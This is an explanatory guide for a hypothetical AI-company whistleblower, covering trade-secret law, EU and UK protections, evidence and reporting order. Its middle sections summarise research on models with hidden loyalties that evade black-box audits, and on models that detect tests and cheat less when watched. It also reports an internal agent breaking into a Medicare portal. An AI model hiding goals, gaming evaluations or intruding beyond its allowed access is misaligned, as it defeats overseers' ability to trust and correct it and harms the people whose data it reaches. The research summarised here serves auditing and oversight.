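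Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticised the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress chose an immunity rather than a defence to spare whistleblowers the cost of a lawsuit, and that the company should have had to produce concrete evidence that Loftus had another purpose. Menell's reading fits the statute better, but the judge faced a real difficulty because Loftus had not made clear which violation of law he suspected and because the documents included customers' health information.

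Later employees have done better. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania applied the immunity to an employee who gave company documents to her own lawyer during a discrimination suit. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), a judge in Ohio dismissed an electricity company's trade-secret claims against a contractor's employee who had used its documents for a complaint to the SEC. Both employees could point to a legal proceeding for which their lawyers needed the documents, whereas Loftus had filed nothing. The engineer's lawyer should therefore write down which laws she thinks the executives broke, and why each document matters, before she hands any over.

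### What judges weigh when an employee copies files

The amount an employee takes can decide the case. Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, suspected the company of hiding inventions the government had a right to use. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data. According to the federal district court in Arizona (2009), she took about 31,762 files, including other companies' trade secrets and a patent application under a national security secrecy order. She had scanned file names and taken whole folders without opening the documents.

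In the Ninth Circuit's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), three judges held that Cafasso had broken her confidentiality agreement by taking company documents. They saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers, but said an employee would have to show why taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to her claim. Cafasso already faced an order to pay $300,000 of the company's legal fees, which she said would probably bankrupt her, and the District of Arizona (2011) added $64,849.50 for the appeal. She had spoken to an Army fraud adviser before copying the files, but he had not asked her to take them and never received them.

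Judges also ask whether the employee needed to take anything. Robert Jennings, a senior tax executive at the technology company JDS Uniphase, kept confidential emails, valuations and legal opinions after the company dismissed him. In *JDS Uniphase Corp. v. Jennings* (E.D. Va. 2007), Judge Ellis ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "is not a license to steal documents and break contracts". Jennings could have told his lawyer everything he knew, including the contents of any notes he had made from the documents, and then subpoenaed the originals.

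The judge acknowledged that some courts might excuse secret copying if an employee could show that the company would otherwise destroy the documents. Jennings never made that claim, but the engineer could, because three executives control the evidence and one of them has probably already switched off the logging. A general fear of deletion may still not be enough. Cafasso also feared it, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against her because she had taken so much.

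Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, chose what to take more carefully but stored it less securely. He reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also emailed files to his personal account, opened some of them on his girlfriend's computer and sent his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. The bank sued him for breach of contract and accused him of deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop.

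In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the Southern District of California considered each disclosure separately. She held that the bank couldn't enforce its agreement against Erhart's reports to regulators, partly because of the SEC's Rule 21F-17. She also allowed his defence for taking the files to proceed. Erhart had sworn that each document related to a specific allegation and that he had properly accessed them all for his job, according to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers.

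The judge even let him keep his defence for the files that had reached his mother and girlfriend. His girlfriend had never looked at them, and his mother had opened the spreadsheet only briefly. But according to the law firm Littler, she ruled that whistleblower law didn't protect his alleged leaks to the New York Times.

In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation by the bank's chief executive, who had called him incompetent. The judge later added $2.4 million for his legal fees, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023). The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), just over ten years after he first contacted regulators. By then the bank had also sued his mother and his former girlfriend, so the engineer has good reason not to store anything with her family.

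Other tribunals have ruled differently. The Employment Law Group reported that a US Labor Department judge found Matthew Vannoy, an employee of the chemical company Celanese, was protected when he copied and removed confidential files. According to *Self Help*, govcwiki's online list of such cases, New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010) that the company could have dismissed Joyce Quinlan for taking documents but not for using them in her discrimination case.

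How the engineer reached the files can matter more than what they contain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal computer-crime law merely by using their existing access for a forbidden purpose. California's statute is broader because it also covers knowingly copying data without permission. The engineer found the settings and meters while doing her job, which helps her. She would lose that advantage if she borrowed an executive's login to read his conversations with the model.

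### Wider exceptions in Europe

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a company can't win a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The exception covers some conduct that breaks no law, and it doesn't limit who may receive the information. A separate exception protects freedom of expression, including freedom of the press.

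The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also protects an employee who qualifies from liability for acquiring or accessing her evidence, unless doing so was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. According to one of the directive's explanatory recitals, this immunity covers copying documents she could lawfully open and removing them from the office, even if her contract forbids it. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that what she disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach, so the directive would not excuse taking everything on a server.

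The directive can also protect a disclosure to the press. An employee normally has to report to the authorities and give them time to act before going public, but she may go public sooner if, for example, someone might destroy the evidence. If the engineer's colleague works in Dublin under an Irish contract, he may be able to copy a page of settings that the engineer could not safely copy in San Francisco. He would still need an Irish lawyer to confirm that the executives' conduct falls under one of the EU laws the directive covers.

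### What the engineer could hand over

No court appears to have ruled on an AI whistleblower who copied logs or weights, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the statutes and older cases. They assume that the engineer had access to the material for her job and takes only what concerns the private copy. For every recipient except the reporter, they also assume that she hands it over in confidence to report a suspected crime.

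| Material | To her lawyer | To an American regulator | To a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own notes, written from memory | Low | Low | Medium: may break her contract and identify her |
| Messages sent to her | Low to medium: some may contain the company's legal advice | Low to medium, once her lawyer has removed any legal advice | High |
| Access logs | Medium: telling is safer than copying | Medium: lower if the regulator asks for specific lines | High: few people could have copied them |
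| Evaluation results | Medium: she must explain why they are relevant | Medium | High: may reveal dangerous abilities |
| Training data | High: bulky, and may contain personal data | High | Very high |
| Model weights | Very high | Very high | Extreme: could release an unguarded model |

Notes are the best place to start. She can write down the name and location of the copy, the three accounts, the dates on the usage meters and what she remembers of the crash report. Judge Ellis would have allowed Jennings to give his lawyer notes like these. She should write them at home on her own device and leave out technical details an investigator wouldn't need.

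Access logs are a harder case because they are the most useful records and the easiest for the executives to erase. Her lawyer could first describe them to the Attorney General's deputies and ask whether they want a copy. A specific request would help show that she copied the logs for an investigation, though it wouldn't guarantee her immunity. If she copies anything, it should be only the few lines that concern the three accounts. She should also leave the originals unchanged and not erase signs of her own search, since deleting files could look like destroying evidence.

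### Why she should leave the weights alone

Model weights are a frontier developer's most valuable trade secret, and a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. An employee can't copy only the relevant part, as she could with a log, so the copying would look as indiscriminate as Cafasso's. A transfer that large might also set off a security alarm and warn the executives. If she lost the drive holding the weights, whoever found it could run a helpful-only model without supervision.

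Judges and legislators have a further reason not to excuse an engineer who takes model weights. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if whistleblower law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Even if the engineer has no such plan, a judge would have to consider whether excusing them would also protect a later employee who does.

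The weights would also prove little in her case. They could show what the model can do, but not who used it, for how long or why nobody kept a record. If she suspected a hidden loyalty, an examiner would eventually need the weights, because such tampering is inside the model. Even then, investigators should collect them under a court order and keep them on secure computers. She only needs to tell investigators where the copy is and, if the company's records already contain its hash (a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents), give them that too.

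### Classified government work

Some of the work frontier developers do for defence and intelligence agencies is classified. Under the Espionage Act, it can be a crime to give national defence information to anyone who isn't entitled to receive it. The engineer's own lawyer, a senator's aide and California's Attorney General may all lack clearance, and even someone with clearance is entitled to the information only if they need it for official work. The trade-secret immunity is not a defence to this charge.

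The usual lawful recipient is an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a government agency. An inspector general can subpoena documents from a contractor and has staff who can receive classified material. Federal law forbids most defence contractors from punishing employees for telling an inspector general about lawbreaking connected with a government contract. But if the executives are using the model only for themselves, the inspector general may have no contract to investigate.

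Employees of intelligence contractors can take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019, however, the acting director at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. Inspectors general have also been less secure in their jobs since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

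If the crash report is marked classified, the engineer should leave it where it is. She shouldn't photograph it or describe its contents to her lawyer, but she can say that she needs a lawyer with clearance. Officials may not classify information to conceal a crime, but she can't safely decide for herself that they have.

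## Checking an allegation without access to the model

Whoever receives the engineer's notes has a few pages from a stranger about a model that nobody outside the company can run. The engineer may be right, but she may also have misread a confidential test or invented part of the story out of a grudge. Running the model would do little to settle this, because her accusation is mostly about how people at the company behaved. Witnesses and ordinary business records can confirm or refute most of that.

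### The engineer's four claims

| Claim | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy exists | The colleague's account; storage records; computing time that no project accounts for | An approval or project code older than the warning |
| Its safeguards and logs are off | The settings and their history; a hash that matches the helpful-only version | A separate log that the engineer didn't know about |
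| Three executives use it | Sign-ins from their own devices, at times that fit their calendars | Sign-ins while they were on a plane; signs that an administrator used their accounts |
| They want leverage over officials | Messages; payments to investigators or data brokers; an approach to one of the officials | A written test plan, a team that knew about it and a report of the results |

Running the copy on 16 chips for five weeks would take 16 × 24 × 35 = 13,440 chip-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour. Finance staff who charge computing to projects might notice $40,000 that isn't assigned to any project. If the company rents its machines, the cloud supplier has its own usage records, which the executives can't erase. The invoice alone may not help, because developers often reserve large blocks of chips at a fixed price and pay the same whether or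 not anyone uses them.

An examiner can also identify the model without running it, by comparing the copy's hash with those the company has recorded. If it matches the hash of the helpful-only version, the two files are the same. If it matches none of them, somebody has changed the file, and the examiner should ask who. The missing logs need more careful interpretation because the security team may keep a restricted log of sensitive tests, in which case the engineer has made an honest mistake.

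Sign-in records show which account was used but don't prove who used it. An assistant may use an executive's account, and an infrastructure engineer may have enough access to create a copy, attach three names to it and label two folders. A recipient should therefore find out early which account made the copy and switched off the logging. If it was the engineer's, she would have serious questions to answer. She should expect to be asked about this and offer her access records before anyone requests them.

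The executives' purpose is the hardest claim to check, but some evidence of it lies outside the company. Under American law, the official can ask credit agencies who has obtained his credit report in the past year. That would show whether a private investigator had bought the report, but not whether a model had found his debts in a leaked database. If he suddenly dropped an inquiry into the company, the timing would be suspicious, but officials drop inquiries for many reasons. A genuine test of influence operations would normally have a plan and a team, and would have little need for a real regulator's debts.

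Confirming the first three claims doesn't confirm the fourth. Suppose a recipient is 95% sure of the first three and thinks that, if they are true, there is a 40% chance that the executives want leverage. The whole accusation is then 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% likely. That is far too low to publicly accuse anyone of blackmail, but the case for preserving the records depends mainly on the first three claims, which the recipient is 95% sure of.

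OpenAI's reported response to California's subpoenas suggests that a company can withhold a great deal, even from an attorney general. Recipients would do well to start with sources the executives don't control, such as the colleague, former staff and, if the law allows it, the cloud supplier.

### When the claim is a hidden loyalty

The engineer has no evidence of a hidden loyalty, but another employee might allege one. Researchers have studied how well examiners can detect such loyalties.

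In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools for reading a model's internal activity, which require its weights, could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes the second finding more mildly, as "mixed success".

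Lamerton and Roger then built models closer to what an employee might allege, training three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did this in about 70% of such conversations and behaved normally otherwise. When they substituted a different politician, the model encouraged the user in at most one conversation in 100.

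The two researchers tested the models from outside, without looking at the weights. They tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. None worked when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, even if they knew what triggered the behavior. When they knew which politician it served, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts, and many techniques still failed every time. An employee who can name the suspected beneficiary therefore helps examiners, but they may still find nothing.

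Examiners can also find a loyalty that isn't there. When the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, more often than the trained one did. To avoid this error, examiners should repeat the test with other names. If they suspect that a model serves its company's chief executive, for example, they should compare how it treats him with how it treats the heads of rival companies.

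Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each was. When one conversation in eight was from the harmful set, five of the seven top-rated conversations were harmful. When about one in 32 was, one of the three top-rated conversations was harmful, which would still be enough to start an investigation. A court can order a company to keep its training data, so even this claim depends partly on files. But an attacker may be able to hide a trait in data that looks harmless, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that inspecting the content is not enough.

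Sheshadri and colleagues got better results without looking inside a model. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation. It succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than this one, partly because the investigator used them poorly.

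This contradicts Lamerton and Roger less than it seems to. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations, while the loyalty to the politician appeared only in rare ones. The training method also mattered a lot. On the models that were hardest to audit, the tools' average success rate was 22%. If outside testers find no hidden loyalty in a model, that is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

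Even a confirmed preference wouldn't show that anyone intended it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model knowing who had made it. To tell whether a preference was deliberate, an investigator would need to know who chose the training data, who approved it and what they wrote to one another.

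### Models that suspect a test

Tests are even less reliable when the model can detect them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave well during testing and act on that loyalty afterward.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been tracking the problem in models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

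Some models, but not all, act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured its behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They are consistent with a result described by Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, where a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested and less when they increased it.

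Developers don't always publish enough for outsiders to correct for this. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internals to look for awareness that the model doesn't mention and try to suppress it.

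The European Commission can demand access to the model, but most recipients of a warning can't. If a warning alleges that a model has a hidden loyalty and the company responds with excellent test results, those recipients should also ask for the training records.

### Asking experts without giving away secrets

An employee can get help with her doubts even if no one yet has the legal power to demand records. In the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of insiders, about half of respondents weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None were confident regulators would understand, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

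The group's Third Opinion service addresses the first problem. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains that an employee submits a question through a tool based on Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. She and the staff choose independent experts together. The staff then contact the experts and relay the questions and answers, so she remains anonymous. She doesn't have to name her employer.

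The engineer might ask, "When a company tests a model for influence operations, who normally knows about it, and what records do they keep?" This question reveals no secret. If three experts replied that such tests often run on restricted copies with a separate log, she could look for that log and, if she found it, might drop the matter. *Launching Third Opinion* lists preventing false alarms as one reason for the service. However, the experts have only her description of the situation and can't tell whether it is correct.

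Officials and reporters could ask an expert the same kind of hypothetical question. But the more exact the question is, the more easily someone at the company could recognise the case if they heard the question.

### Matched deposits and the value of a second report

Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, tries to find other people who know about the same problem. An employee can deposit what she knows, and the deposit can stay closed until somebody else's information matches it. Callisto, an American nonprofit, similarly matches survivors of sexual assault who name the same attacker. Psst has experience with concerns about conduct that breaks no law, and AIWI says it can draw on Third Opinion's experts for AI cases. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that Psst works only in English and, for now, accepts information only about the technology industry and government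 agencies.

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why a match is valuable. Suppose that a recipient initially gives the private copy one chance in ten of existing, which means odds of 1 to 9. Someone in the engineer's position would report a copy in 45% of cases where it exists, and in 5% of cases where it doesn't, through error or malice. Her report is nine times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by nine:

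- After her report, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 1 to 1. The probability is 50%.
- After a second, independent report of the same quality, the odds are 1 × 9 = 9, or 9 to 1. The probability is 90%.

Now suppose the second person has seen nothing himself and heard the story from the engineer. He might back her in 60% of cases where she is right and 40% where she is wrong. His report is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so even odds rise to 1.5 to 1 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. If he would repeat whatever she told him, the probability would stay at 50%.

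The engineer's colleague would fall in between. If he looks at the settings himself, he can confirm that she read them correctly and didn't make them up. But if somebody forged the settings, both of them would be fooled. An accountant who had independently noticed $40,000 of unexplained computing would add more than the colleague. Recipients should ask each witness how they know, preferably before the witnesses have discussed it with each other.

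Matching could fail in a case like this one because probably only two people saw the copy, and a deposit that waits for a match might stay closed while the executives delete the evidence. Matching works better for a pattern that many employees each see part of, such as repeated pressure to skip safety reviews. The engineer could still make a deposit, but she shouldn't wait for it to open before warning someone else.

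### Records that executives cannot quietly change

All these checks would be easier if the company had prepared for them. The most useful preparation is a tamper-evident log, which shows whether anyone has altered it. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. If an executive deletes Tuesday's entry, the hash in Wednesday's entry no longer matches the entry before it. He could recalculate every later hash, so the company should send the latest one to an outsider every hour. The outsider can't read the log from the hash but can later prove that somebody rewrote the log.

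A log cannot record what happens after someone switches it off, so it should record the shutdown itself and add an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, to make any gap obvious. A different team, or the cloud supplier, should also measure computing time.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve each new deployment, and that a record state who they were, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They also recommend that the company regularly compare the hashes of running models with those of approved versions. If these comparisons had covered every machine, they would have shown that nobody had approved the model the engineer found. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many such measures slow researchers down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that strict limits on access to the training process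 should apply to executives too.

An outside audit can uncover things that a company has missed in its own records, even before the auditors receive any files. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it found three break-ins. In August, while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But the executives' copy has no transcripts, so an auditor who only reads transcripts would never find it. Companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, and those auditors should also compare the list of approved models with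 what is running on the chips.

American companies must preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime, even if the investigation hasn't begun. Neither rule requires a company to create logs.

Financial regulators go further and require American stockbrokers to keep their business messages for at least three years, in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The SEC has fined firms heavily because their staff, including senior managers, did business on private messaging apps that the firms didn't record. If legislators required frontier developers to keep similar records of how they use helpful-only models, running one without logs would itself be an offence. The engineer could then report the five missing weeks without having to prove what the executives were doing.

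## How fast each recipient moves, and in what order to approach them

Even good evidence is of little use if the executives delete the copy, or finish what they are doing with it, before anyone acts. The engineer needs to know how quickly each recipient can act. The order also matters, because each person who hears the warning might let it reach the executives.

### Legal deadlines and recorded times

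The observed times in the table run from a warning, or from when an incident became known, to the first public binding act.

| Recipient | Legal deadline | Observed time | Fastest act open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | None | A few weeks from the conflict of October 2023 to Altman's dismissal | Suspend accounts and have records copied, the same day |
| Internal reporting channel | Monthly updates to the reporter; quarterly reports to directors | No published case | Alert outside directors, the same day |
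| OpenAI Foundation; Anthropic's trust | None | No known case | Require safeguards (Foundation's committee); replace directors (trust) |
| California's Attorney General | None | Ten weeks from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to a subpoena; almost 17 to a lawsuit | Ask a judge for a search warrant or restraining order, the same day |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None for its own response | No clear power to bind a company | Pass the report to another authority |
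| European AI Office | Its own promises: receipt in 7 working days, feedback in 3 months | Almost five weeks from the same disclosure to formal requests for information | Order interim measures |
| AI safety institutes | None | No power to bind a company | Refer the report to investigators, the same day |
| Congress | None | Ten months from the Backpage subpoena to a court order enforcing it | Issue a subpoena, if the chair agrees |
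| SEC | None for acting on a tip | About four years from Facebook's discovery of the data misuse to a settlement | Issue a subpoena, once the commissioners vote |
| FTC | None | Twelve weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to subpoenas | Issue a subpoena |
| Courts | In California, a hearing within 15 days of an order made without notice, or 22 for good cause | About a week in xAI's suit against Li; just over three months to refuse Musk's request | Grant a restraining order within hours |
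| Journalists | None | No power to bind; OpenAI gave up its equity threat six days after the first story | Publish within days |

Most of these deadlines require the recipient to tell somebody something, and none requires an authority to stop misconduct by a certain date. The AI Office also promises to tell a whistleblower within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle her case, according to Pingen. An engineer might therefore wait nearly three weeks to learn that she has written to the wrong office.

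The observed times are a rough guide, because each comes from one or two cases and few of the cases involved leadership misuse. California served its subpoena about an attack that had already ended, and its investigators might move faster if they thought a crime was ongoing. The AI Office sent its requests to more than 30 providers, so the attack may not have prompted them. SEC investigations are usually secret, and the agency had probably demanded documents from Facebook long before the settlement.

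Preparation accounts for much of the gap between the observed times and the fastest possible ones. Officials have to decide whether they believe the report, find a law that applies and work out which records to ask for. The engineer's lawyer can shorten this preparation by bringing a signed statement and a list of the relevant records.

### The Medicare breach that Australia learned of three months later

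An authority can't start work until it hears about the problem. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The delay had three parts:

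- From 19 June to 12 August, 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, during a review of billions of training and test runs.
- From 12 August to 10 September, another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- From 10 to 19 September, nine more days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the government's own AI Safety Institute.

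The total was 92 days, and 83 of them had passed before OpenAI sent its email. For at least 29 days, people at the company knew about a break-in that the Australian government didn't know about. An employee who spoke up on 12 August could have saved most of that time.

The government lost time too. OpenAI sent its message about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and staff confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The engineer's lawyer should therefore call a named official and say at once that executives may be blackmailing a regulator.

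Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, 17 days after the prime minister's office heard of the breach. Altman did not attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat.

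OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or kept its access, so the delay may have done little harm. It would matter much more if the intruder still had access, or if executives were still using a private model.

### Copies made in hours, attacks of days and schemes of months

Someone with the right access can copy a model in an afternoon. If the weights fill one terabyte, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer them in a little over two hours. Once the transfer has begun, only the company's own security staff are likely to stop it, and they need an automatic alarm or a rule that two people must approve large transfers. A judge could later order the thief to hand over the copy, and prosecutors could send him to prison, but nobody could be sure that he hadn't made another.

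The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A court can issue an order in that time, but OpenAI learned of the attack only days after it ended. The company could have shut down its computers if it had been watching them. An attorney general or regulator would almost always get involved after an attack like this had ended, and could only investigate, punish and try to prevent the next one.

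A scheme to gain leverage over officials takes longer. The fictional chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story needed about a month, and the engineer's three executives have already had five weeks. Her company's board could interrupt them, or the Attorney General could with a judge's help. The AI Office could try an interim measure, but somebody in California would have to obey it. A subpoena from the SEC, the FTC or a congressional committee might frighten the executives into stopping, but any penalties would probably come years later. A newspaper might frighten them sooner. The safety institutes and the Office of Emergency Services would need someone else to act.

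Even when the scheme is slow, the engineer could lose her evidence within minutes of a leak. She is therefore better off with a recipient who takes three days and keeps quiet than with one who calls the company within the hour.

### What European law says about the order

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) lets an employee report inside her company first or go straight to an authority, including an EU body such as the AI Office. Governments must encourage internal reports, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation.

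The EU directive's explanatory recitals give examples of when an authority would be better placed than the employer to act on a report, including when the person with ultimate responsibility is involved in the breach and when someone might conceal or destroy evidence. Both examples closely match the engineer's situation.

The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of doing so. A national authority must also acknowledge a report within seven days, unless a reply might expose the person who sent it. It must then give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the engineer's colleague in Dublin reported to an Irish authority on 7 December 2026, he should have an acknowledgement by 14 December and feedback by early March, or early June at the latest. As feedback, the authority could simply tell him what it plans to do.

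An employee who goes public keeps the directive's protection in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would probably fail to deal with the breach, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding.
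- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation.

The employee needs a reason to think that an authority would fail, not just her employer, or that waiting for an authority is dangerous. Distrust of her employer is not enough, because she can go to an authority without telling the company. The conditions don't apply where a country's own laws on freedom of expression protect people who go directly to the press.

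If an employer punishes someone who followed these rules, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good grounds. No contract can take these rights away.

### Britain's tiers and California's free choice

Under British law, a worker must show more to be protected the further outside her employer she takes her warning. At a minimum, for any disclosure to be protected under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, she must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest and that her information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs, including a cover-up.

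| Whom the worker tells | What she needs besides the basic test |
|---|---|
| Her lawyer, to get legal advice | Nothing more |
| Her employer | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person (a body or individual on the official list) | A reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a newspaper | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, a reasonable decision to tell that recipient, and one of the three reasons below |
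| Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious wrong | The same conditions, but without any of the three reasons |

A worker can give any of these reasons for telling someone outside the first three groups: she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for telling the employer or a prescribed person, she has already told one of them, or she expects the evidence to disappear if she tells her employer. The last reason counts only if no prescribed person covers the matter.

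An engineer in London could argue that secret leverage over a senator and a regulator is exceptionally serious. She wouldn't know whether a tribunal agreed until after she had spoken, and the tribunal would consider whom she told. It might accept a disclosure to a careful specialist reporter more readily than a post to a million followers. A confidentiality clause couldn't stop her from making a protected disclosure, but she would lose her protection if she committed a crime by making it.

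California employees can report internally or go straight to outside authorities, but the state set no deadline for its Attorney General to respond. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The law also doesn't require the authorities that receive reports to keep the sender's identity confidential, so the engineer's lawyer should ask the deputies to promise confidentiality before naming her.

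If three colleagues told a newspaper the same thing, the one in Dublin might well be protected, the one in London would have an arguable case, and the one in San Francisco might have no protection.

### Why most whistleblowers start inside

According to the European Union, studies show that most whistleblowers report within their own organisation. Similarly, the National Law Review reported that about 60% of SEC award winners in 2021 were current or former insiders, and that three-quarters of those insiders had either reported internally first or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

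That figure is now harder to update because, as JD Supra notes, the SEC no longer publishes it. Insiders may also have been becoming less likely to report internally first. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) that a larger share of successful insiders had skipped internal reporting that year than before.

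These numbers describe what people do but don't show that it works. If a company fixes a problem after the first complaint, the employee may have nothing left to tell the SEC, so the data leave out many successes. They also leave out people who complained internally, suffered for it and gave up.

The engineer has good reasons to report inside the company first. Someone there may know about a separate log that she missed, and could clear up the mistake in an afternoon without harming anyone's reputation. If she is right, a director can have the three accounts suspended before a regulator has opened a file. The European Union encourages internal reports because information should quickly reach the people closest to a problem who have the power to fix it. In this case, the people closest to the problem are the suspects, so these reasons support telling an independent director but not her manager.

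To illustrate the stakes with invented numbers, suppose there is a 38% chance that the executives are seeking leverage, as in the earlier example, and a 50% chance that they would hear about an internal question and delete the records.

- If she asks inside first, the chance of losing the evidence of a real crime is 0.38 × 0.5 = 19%.
- If she goes to discreet investigators first, the chance that they disturb an innocent test is 1 − 0.38 = 62%.

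Asking inside first is better only if a needless investigation does more than about 31% (0.19 ÷ 0.62) as much harm as losing the evidence. Quietly copying some records does an honest company far less harm than that. A front-page accusation of blackmail might do more, which is a reason to approach the press last. If the engineer can reach a director who would keep the secret, the 50% falls and asking inside becomes more attractive.

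### The engineer's first three days

On Monday the engineer writes her notes at home and finds a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. If she can't afford one, AIWI can direct her to free legal guidance. The lawyer drafts a sworn statement, finds out which directors have no close ties to the chief executive, and looks for false statements to investors. If the lawyer finds any, he or she files a written tip with the SEC that evening, because Dodd-Frank's protection doesn't cover a dismissal before the tip.

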